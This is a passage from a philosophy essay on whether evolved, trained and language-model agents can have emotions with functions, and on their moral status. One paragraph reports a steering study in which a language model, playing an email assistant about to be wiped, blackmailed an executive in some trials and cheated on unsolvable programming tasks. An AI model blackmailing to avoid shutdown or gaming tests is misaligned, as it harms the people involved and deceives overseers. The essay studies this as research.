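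The competitors might instead be parts of the network, such as its connections. Ordinary training changes the strengths of connections but removes none of them, so none outlasts another. But if an engineer limited the number of connections and kept deleting the least useful, the survivors would be much like Garson's synapses.

Behaviour is a better candidate. A reinforcement learner tries actions, and those that bring reward become more frequent while others become less frequent. When the probability of turning left rises to 0.531, the probability of turning right must fall to 0.469. This is close to Garson's case of the infant who keeps the cry that brings its father. One could treat the occasions for acting as a resource that the behaviours share, though calling the behaviours a population is a stretch.

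Even if this works for actions, it does not extend to the learned reward. The inner loop tries out different actions, but the outer loop calculates how to change a single reward instead of trying out alternatives. On Garson's theory, the case for a function is therefore weaker for the learned reward, even though it is the part of the agent that most resembles an evolved aversion.

### Estimating a gradient from a population

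An *evolution strategy* lies between gradient descent and selection. Oh and colleagues list an earlier method, Evolved Policy Gradients, that used one as its outer loop to find a rule for updating policies. A common version makes n random variants of the current parameters η, scores each of them, and estimates the gradient as

(1/nσ) × Σ F(η + σεᵢ) εᵢ

where εᵢ is the random change in variant i, σ sets how large the changes are, and F is the score.

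If a reward weight is 1.0, and variants with weights of 0.9 and 1.1 score 4 and 6, the estimated slope is (6 − 4)/0.2, or 10. With a step size of 0.005, the new weight is 1.05, which neither variant had. The program then discards both variants and makes new ones around 1.05.

This procedure has variation and differences in success, but it is unclear whether it has reproduction. All the variants could be called parents of the next weight, with better ones contributing more. However, a variant that scores below average pushes the next weight away from itself, whereas an unsuccessful animal only leaves fewer offspring.

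With many variants and very small changes, the estimate comes close to the exact gradient. Two reward functions could then go through nearly the same series of values, one by trying variants and the other by calculating the gradient. If only the first process counts as selection, only the first reward function has a selected-effects function, although the two were equally useful at every stage. Someone who thinks that functions depend on history can accept this, since the histories differ, but it is hard to see why this difference should matter so much.

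There was also little evidence about its practical importance. Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025) noted in *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* that there was a severe lack of comparisons between ways of meta-learning such algorithms before their study.

### Functions from training

Butlin (2022) argues in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* that learning can create functions without a population because, like selection, it makes things persist on account of their effects. Training a network preserves combinations of weights that have the right effects and changes those that have the wrong ones.

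Something can persist because of an effect without that effect being its function. A leak in a gas hose may last because the gas poisons anyone who tries to repair it, but nobody thinks poisoning people is the leak's function. Butlin follows the philosopher Nicholas Shea, who avoids this problem by naming particular processes that create functions, including natural selection and learning from feedback. Shea includes learning because, like selection, it builds complex systems that let organisms achieve outcomes reliably.

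For most of training, nearly every step changes nearly every weight, so "preserves" is not a very accurate word for what training does to them. It becomes more accurate once the network does well. The gradient is then close to zero on average, and the weights stay roughly the same because of what they do. Similarly, a reward function in an outer loop stops changing when no small change to it would help the agent learn better.

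Butlin's account also explains both function and malfunction, which is what makes selected-effects theory attractive. The learned reward in the three-object world punishes approaches to object B because punishing them increased what agents achieved over their lives. If damage to the network made it reward B instead, it would be natural to call this a malfunction. Garson's parity argument therefore seems to count against Garson's own requirement of a population. If requiring reproduction is arbitrary because the theory explains function and malfunction without it, requiring a population may be arbitrary too. Garson could answer that without this requirement, the theory would assign functions to gas leaks. Shea's list excludes them, but this answers the objection only if there is a principled reason for what is on the list.

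Butlin distinguishes having a function from having a goal. AlexNet, a 2012 program that labels images, learned from the correct label for each image, and its answers did not affect which image came next. Butlin thinks it has the function of classifying images but pursues no goal. DQN, a 2015 system that learned to play Atari games, is different because it learned to take actions that lead to rewards several moves later. Butlin thinks this is enough to make it an agent with goals, although a minimal one.

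Butlin holds that a network trained to copy DQN's moves one at a time would not be an agent, even though it would play the same way, because its training was not sensitive to the later effects of its moves. Butlin also accepts that Swampman would not be an agent at first. This view also makes agency depend on history, but learning within one lifetime can provide that history.

Butlin reached a similar conclusion about language models such as GPT-3, which learn to predict the next word in existing text. Their predictions during this training do not affect the text that follows, so the training gives them no goals. Developers have since also used reinforcement learning to train such models on multi-step tasks, which makes the resulting systems better candidates for agency by Butlin's standard.

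### Training with a single loop

Most reinforcement learning has no outer loop. An engineer writes the reward function, and training changes only what the agent learns from it. Neither selection among agents nor training has shaped the reward function, so on the accounts discussed here its only purpose is the one the engineer gave it. The same would be true of a hand-written penalty for seeing predators, even if its value exactly matched the penalty that evolved in Kanagawa and Doya's prey.

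What the agent learns has a better claim to having a function. Suppose the engineer rewards only food and survival, and the agent learns from narrow escapes that the sight of a predator predicts a loss. It then gives a low value to states with a predator nearby. On Butlin's account, this learned estimate can have the function of keeping the agent away from predators. On Garson's theory, the habit of turning away may have that function because it displaced other habits, but the estimate does not, because it did not outlast any alternative. On Neander's account, neither the estimate nor the habit has a function.

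A learned value might also have what Millikan calls a derived function, which a thing gets from the device that produced it. Garson reports that the philosopher Brandon Conley uses this idea to explain how synapses can have functions without reproducing. An animal's learned fears could get functions in the same way, from the evolved learning mechanisms that produce them. A learning algorithm has no biological ancestors, but engineers copy methods such as Q-learning because earlier copies worked. If that gives the algorithm a function, then the low value that a trained but not evolved agent places on the sight of a predator can have one too, even though no ancestor of the agent ever met a predator.

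## Evolved and trained agents compared: a test of the history requirement

An agent that was trained but did not evolve has no emotions under any definition that requires evolutionary ancestors. It may still have states that resemble emotions as closely as any that have evolved in simulations. Researchers have found such states in a small reinforcement learner and in large language models, and how reasonable the history requirement seems depends partly on what those states do.

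### Eight patterns in a lunar lander

In *A generic self-learning emotional framework for machines*, Hernández-Marcos and Ros (2024) propose that every emotion corresponds to a pattern over time in quantities that matter to a living being, such as recent and expected rewards. If an agent's rewards have been average and its expectations suddenly drop well below average, the pattern is fear. If its expectations drop only to average, the pattern is anger, because the threat looks manageable. "Average" means the agent's own past average, so an agent used to good results counts a mediocre one as bad.

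Hernández-Marcos and Ros tested the idea on an agent that had already learned to land a simulated spacecraft. They recorded its rewards and its estimates of future reward in 20-step sequences, and trained a neural network on 20,220 of these to compress each one into five numbers. A clustering program then sorted the compressed, unlabelled sequences into eight groups, which the researchers named distress, concern, fear, neutral, excitement, satisfaction, and optimism in two strengths. Human observers rated how pleasant, intense and in control each state seemed. Their ratings largely agreed with one another and with what psychologists report about the emotions of the same names.

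The network found the groups, but the researchers named them using a table of reference patterns they had written. They used a table with 30 patterns instead of 25 because it fitted two of the groups better. The agent could already land before anyone looked for emotions in its records, so the eight patterns describe its experience but did not help it land. In the full framework, the five numbers feed back into the agent's policy, so they would affect its behaviour.

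### Emotion concepts in language models

People wrote most of the text that language models learn to predict. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) studied Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. For each of 171 emotions, they had the model write 1,200 short stories about characters who felt the emotion but never named it. They then averaged the model's internal activity over each emotion's stories and subtracted the average for all emotions, which gave a list of numbers, called a vector, for each emotion.

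The vectors respond to meaning, not just to emotional words. For example, when a user mentions taking a painkiller for a bad back, the model's activity along some vectors changes as the stated dose goes from safe to dangerous.

The vectors also influence what the model does. Researchers can "steer" the model by adding a vector to its activity while it works. In one test, the model played an email assistant that learned it was about to be wiped and that the executive responsible was having an affair. It resorted to blackmail in 22% of trials without steering, in 72% when the researchers added a little of the "desperate" vector, and in none when they subtracted it. On programming tasks that had no honest solution, the model cheated about 5% of the time when they strongly subtracted the same vector and about 70% of the time when they strongly added it. In at least one case, the model cheated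 without any sign of desperation in its wording.

Similar vectors exist in much smaller models. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) covers nine models and reports that steering changed behaviour at every size tested, down to 124 million parameters. *Emotions Where Art Thou* (2025) found that steering works across languages, though least well in Hindi. But changing the tone of a text is easier than producing anything like an angry agent. In *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026), a model's sentences stayed fluent when it was steered toward joy, but steering toward anger produced garbled profanity.

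Sofroniew and colleagues call these states functional emotions but do not claim that the model feels anything. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) argues that even the term "functional emotions" may be too strong. Human writing contains the relations among fear, anger, joy and shame, so a model could learn them without having emotions. Steering doesn't rule this out, because the model uses its learned representations of emotions to predict text, and changing them would change its output either way. States that track the model's own past and circumstances would be better evidence.

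Some of Sofroniew and colleagues' own results support this objection. The same vectors respond to the emotions of the assistant, the user and characters in fiction. Their method could also extract a vector for hunger, but that would not show that the model was hungry.

Goldenberg and Gross (2026) raise a different objection in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* They think emotions interpret a situation and then reorganise how the whole system processes information. Fear, for example, narrows attention and speeds up decisions for as long as the episode lasts. They argue that the model partly does the first but shows no sign of the second. This fits the finding that the vectors mostly follow whichever emotion matters for the next few words. Goldenberg and Gross also claim that the model's attention does not narrow at all, but experiments on its outputs cannot establish that.

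They would accept that a language model had emotions if its emotion-like states produced this kind of sustained reorganisation. They do not require the system to be biological, since they think a group of people can be collectively afraid without having a single body. They do not mention evolution in either of their two conditions.

### Applying the six criteria

The table applies the criteria from Tooby and Cosmides, Nesse, and Griffiths. The meta-learned agent comes from Zheng and colleagues' three-object world and has a learned punishment for approaching the worthless object.

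| Criterion | Evolved prey | Evolved fish | Meta-learned agent | Lunar lander | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heritable variation among ancestors | Yes | Yes, in how easily they became afraid | No | No | No |
| Selection for an effect | Probably | Yes, on what triggers fear | No | No | No |
| A problem that recurred over generations | Yes | Yes | Only over training lifetimes | Only over practice landings | No |
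| Coordination of several processes | Very little | Yes, by design | Very little | No | Disputed |
| Present today because of that selection | Probably | Partly | No | No | No |
| Shared ancestry with animal emotions | No | No | No | No | No, though learned from descriptions of them |

The entries for the prey include "probably" because drift remains possible in any one run, although the effect of the predators' mouth size is good evidence of selection.

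The prey do badly on coordination because their aversion works only through learning. When a prey animal sees a predator, its field of view does not change and its hunger does not decrease.

The fish meet this criterion much better because fear immediately redirects their attention. *Computational animal welfare* treats such a state as the decisive one in an animal because it determines which survival circuits will process a stimulus.

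But the researchers built this arrangement in. Selection could change only 23 genes, and none of them could remove fear or change what it makes a fish attend to. The fish could presumably still have evolved responses so weak that they were never afraid, but they did not do so in an environment where schools of predators attacked four times in every standard generation. Selection therefore helps explain why the fish still become afraid, so the entry is "partly".

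Selection probably gave the prey an aversion that coordinates very little, while the fish have a well-coordinated state that selection only adjusted. Tooby and Cosmides' definition requires the coordination itself to have evolved because it helped the agent's ancestors, and neither simulation produced a state like that.

The last entry for the language model is open to dispute, because human emotion did influence the model's emotion vectors. Their main dimensions, pleasantness and arousal, match those that psychologists find in people, and Sofroniew and colleagues attribute this to the human text used in training. But a model can acquire these features from human text without being descended from humans. Griffiths cares about shared mechanisms, and a model trained on descriptions of fear may reproduce what frightened people say and choose without sharing any of the mechanisms that produce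 their behavior.

### Four agents with the same aversion

The agents in the table differ in many ways besides their histories. To remove the other differences, suppose that four prey agents have identical bodies, networks and learning rules, and the same weight of −20 for seeing predators.

- The evolved agent inherited the weight from ancestors that survived because of it.
- The trained agent got it from gradient descent, which lowered the weight step by step because lower values led to longer lives.
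- An engineer typed the weight into the third agent.
- The fourth agent got it by chance.

Given the same experiences, the four agents learn to turn away from predators at the same rate and can't be told apart by anything they do.

The agent with the accidental weight is much less far-fetched than Swampman. In Kanagawa and Doya's simulation, the random changes between parent and child follow a bell-like curve with long tails (a Student's t distribution with two degrees of freedom and a scale of 0.4). A drop of 20 is 50 times the scale, and the chance of a drop of at least t times the scale is roughly

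1 / (2t²)

which for t = 50 is 1 in 5,000. A run with about 500 generations of several hundred prey should therefore contain dozens of such jumps. Whenever one happens to the child of a parent with a weight near zero, the child has a strong aversion that its parent lacked.

Four views of emotion give different verdicts on these agents. "Eligible" means only that the agent's history does not rule out fear.

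| View | Evolved | Trained by gradient descent | Typed in | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict: only selection among ancestors counts | Eligible | Not eligible | Not eligible | Not eligible |
| Liberal: training counts too | Eligible | Eligible | Depends on how the engineer chose it | Not eligible |
| Common descent with animals | Not eligible | Not eligible | Not eligible | Not eligible |
| Present organisation | Same verdict for all | Same verdict for all | Same verdict for all | Same verdict for all |

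A defender of the strict view can point out that many useful categories depend on origin. A perfect forgery of a banknote is physically the same as a real one, but it is still a forgery. Origin also determines what counts as a fault. If faulty sensors made all four agents avoid food, the aversion would be malfunctioning in the evolved agent. It could not malfunction in the agent with the accidental weight, because there it never had a function. This difference is real, but examining the agents' present condition would not reveal it.

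The comparison with banknotes is only partly convincing. People care where a banknote came from because money would stop working if anyone could print it. It is less obvious why someone who wants to know whether an animal is afraid should care about its ancestors.

The liberal view, which is close to Butlin's, requires that some process kept or changed the aversion because of its effects. Selection and gradient descent both qualify. The engineer's agent is harder to classify because the answer depends on how the engineer chose the weight. An engineer who tried −5, −10 and −20 and kept the weight that let prey live longest carried out a crude version of the same process, but one who chose a weight without considering its effects did not.

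On the liberal view, the agents also differ less than the table suggests. All four learn to turn away from predators because turning away reduces punishment. That habit has the same history in each agent, including the one whose weight is an accident. If learning creates functions, the habit has a function in all four agents, and they differ only in whether the punishment that trained it also has one.

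On the common-descent view, none of the four agents belongs in the same category as animals, even if they have something that works like fear. One point in the view's favor is that we would learn nothing about these agents from discoveries about fear in rats, such as which part of the brain produces it.

Simulation weakens the link between descent and mechanism. The prey in Kanagawa and Doya's separate runs did not inherit their aversion to predators from a common ancestor, so the aversions are only analogous. Yet they work in the same way, because the same program supplied the sensors and the reward formula. Findings about one population would therefore carry over to the others without shared descent.

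The remaining view is that only present organisation matters, so either all four agents are afraid or none is. Nguyen argues similarly that if two synthetic cells match particle for particle and a part of one has a biological function, the matching part of the other has it too. Nguyen assumes that a function depends only on what an organism is like in itself. Selected-effects theorists deny this, so the argument is unlikely to persuade them. It also would not show that the four agents have functions, because Nguyen ties biological functions to what is good for a living thing.

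Richmond's argument about Davidson and Swampman in the laboratory works better for evolved and trained agents. A researcher who wanted to predict or change an agent's behaviour would gain nothing from knowing where its weights came from.

This view does not imply that machines have emotions. If an emotion has to coordinate several processes at once, none of the four agents is afraid, because the weight only adds to a reward.

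None of the views covers what the agents feel. If feelings depend only on a being's present condition, all four agents feel the same, and they may well feel nothing. Someone who accepts the strict view could agree with this and still hold that only one of the agents has a state with the function of fear.

### A dilemma for the history requirement

The four agents create a problem for the view that emotions require a certain kind of history. If only selection among ancestors counts, whether an agent has an emotion can depend on a past that makes no difference to how it works now. If training also counts, trained agents can have emotions too, so evolution isn't required.

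To see how serious the first problem is, suppose that the prey animal with the accidental weight survives and passes the weight to its young. Over many generations the weight spreads because it keeps prey away from predators. On the strict view, the first animal was not afraid of predators, but its distant descendants can be. Yet all of them receive the same punishment when they see a predator and learn from it by the same rule. The strict view therefore implies that fear can appear in a lineage without any change inside the animals.

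One reply is that the change is real but happens in the population. Most of the prey now alive have a weight near −20 because the aversion saved their ancestors, an explanation that didn't apply to the first animal. The lack of a sharp starting point isn't a serious problem, since new species don't have one either.

This reply shows that the historical category helps explain why a trait is common, but not that the category is *fear*. When people ask whether an animal is afraid, they usually want to know what is happening to that animal. The strict view can count one animal as afraid and another as not afraid even when the same thing is happening in both. Tooby and Cosmides could sensibly limit their claim to how emotions arose on Earth, but that would mean giving up the history requirement.

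A defender who prefers the liberal version can reply that admitting trained agents does little harm, because a suitable history would only make them candidates for emotion. They would still have to meet the other criteria. The lunar lander would fail because its eight patterns do not coordinate anything.

The liberal version is also useful for understanding language models. Most of a language model's training preserves whatever helps it predict text, so the function of the "desperate" vector seems to be predicting what desperate people will say and do. A novelist can use an understanding of jealousy in a similar way without being jealous. On this account, the vector's function differs from that of desperation itself.

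Later training could add another function. After a model has learned to predict text, its developers train it to act as an assistant, and a vector might survive this stage because it improves the assistant's behaviour. Sofroniew and colleagues compared the model before and after this stage and found that its emotional responses to prompts stayed similar overall, with correlations of 0.83 for neutral prompts and 0.67 for emotionally difficult ones. The training made the model more brooding and gloomy and less playful and exuberant, and the change was much the same for both kinds of prompt. That looks more like a general change in the assistant's manner than a set of responses adapted to particular problems. However, the researchers were not testing for functions, so the evidence doesn't settle whether the training added one.

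Someone who thinks only present organisation matters could reach a similar conclusion without mentioning training, because the vectors respond equally to anyone's emotions. But the vectors' history explains why they do, and suggests what further training would have to change.

The liberal version therefore seems easier to defend. It still explains how a state can malfunction, which is the main attraction of historical accounts, and the result does not depend on whether a process involved reproduction. However, it does not reserve emotions for evolved creatures, as some people wanted the requirement to do. Its defenders must also still claim that the agent with the accidental weight differs from the others in some way that matters, although the difference is now only in the weight and not in what the agent learned.

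### Moral status

If evolved prey had a state with the function of fear, breeding them in an arena full of predators might seem wrong. Whether it is wrong depends on whether anything can be good or bad for the prey, and on whether that matters morally. In the early 2010s, the philosopher John Basl discussed both questions in *Machines as Moral Patients We Shouldn't Care About (Yet)*.

Basl distinguishes two kinds of interest. *Psychological interests* require a capacity for attitudes toward one's experiences. A being that had the sensation of pain but could not mind it would not be worse off for having it. *Teleo interests* require only that a thing be organised toward ends. Pouring acid on a maple tree is bad for the tree, even though it has no attitudes, because natural selection has given its parts ends such as growing leaves.

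Many environmental ethicists accept that plants have teleo interests but deny that machines do, because a machine's ends come from its makers. Basl rejects this distinction. People grow maize for their own use, but a drought is still bad for maize they have abandoned. Human intentions also helped to shape dogs, but dogs' interests are their own. Basl concludes that if plants and other organisms without feelings have teleo interests, machines do too.

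On Basl's account, the evolved prey have an interest in avoiding predators if their aversion has that function. The agent whose engineer set the weight by hand to keep it safe also has this interest, because Basl allows a designer's intentions to create ends. A history of selection is one of several sources of interests, so the account does not support the strict view of emotion.

Basl also thinks that these interests hardly matter in practice, because legitimate psychological interests always outweigh them. For example, people who don't want children may have a healthy reproductive system disabled. Scientists may grow and destroy a million trees to learn something important about the origin of plant life, if this has no other bad effects. By the same reasoning, researchers may let simulated prey be eaten to learn how fear evolves. Basl admits that the argument won't convince someone who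 objects to destroying the trees.

The prey's "punishment" is a negative number in a learning rule, and nothing in the simulation indicates that they mind it, so the word can make their situation sound worse than the evidence suggests. A complete record of their ancestors could establish what the aversion is for, but not whether the prey feel it.

Witkowski and Schwitzgebel (2024), in *The Ethics of Life as It Could Be*, are more open to the idea that artificial life could matter morally. They doubt that what a being is made of settles whether it matters, and they list consciousness, the capacity for pleasure and suffering, cognition and social relationships among the possible grounds for moral concern. Emotion may not be necessary. They cite the philosopher David Chalmers, who imagines a being with rich conscious thought but no pleasure or pain. It seems wrong to treat such a being as worthless.

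They also argue that people may have special obligations to what they create, much as parents have to their children. Artificial beings would be vulnerable because of their creators' choices and could not have agreed to this in advance. If that is right, researchers who let fear evolve instead of choosing its weight themselves would still be responsible, because they build the arena and supply the predators.

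History could matter morally in another way. Witkowski and Schwitzgebel suggest that people would hesitate to destroy microbes found on another world, even if the microbes felt nothing, and that an unusual origin might make such life more worth preserving. An evolved digital lineage could have some value of this kind, though it might have less if anyone could recreate it by rerunning the program from the same starting point. But Witkowski and Schwitzgebel find it troubling to value beings less because they are replaceable, since people might reason the same way about one another.

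When consciousness is uncertain, they recommend a policy of not creating AI systems if it would be unclear whether those systems deserve the same moral consideration as humans. Kanagawa and Doya's prey, each with one small network, are far too simple to raise that doubt. The policy doesn't depend on whether a system evolved, so it would apply equally to much more elaborate simulated animals and to future language models.
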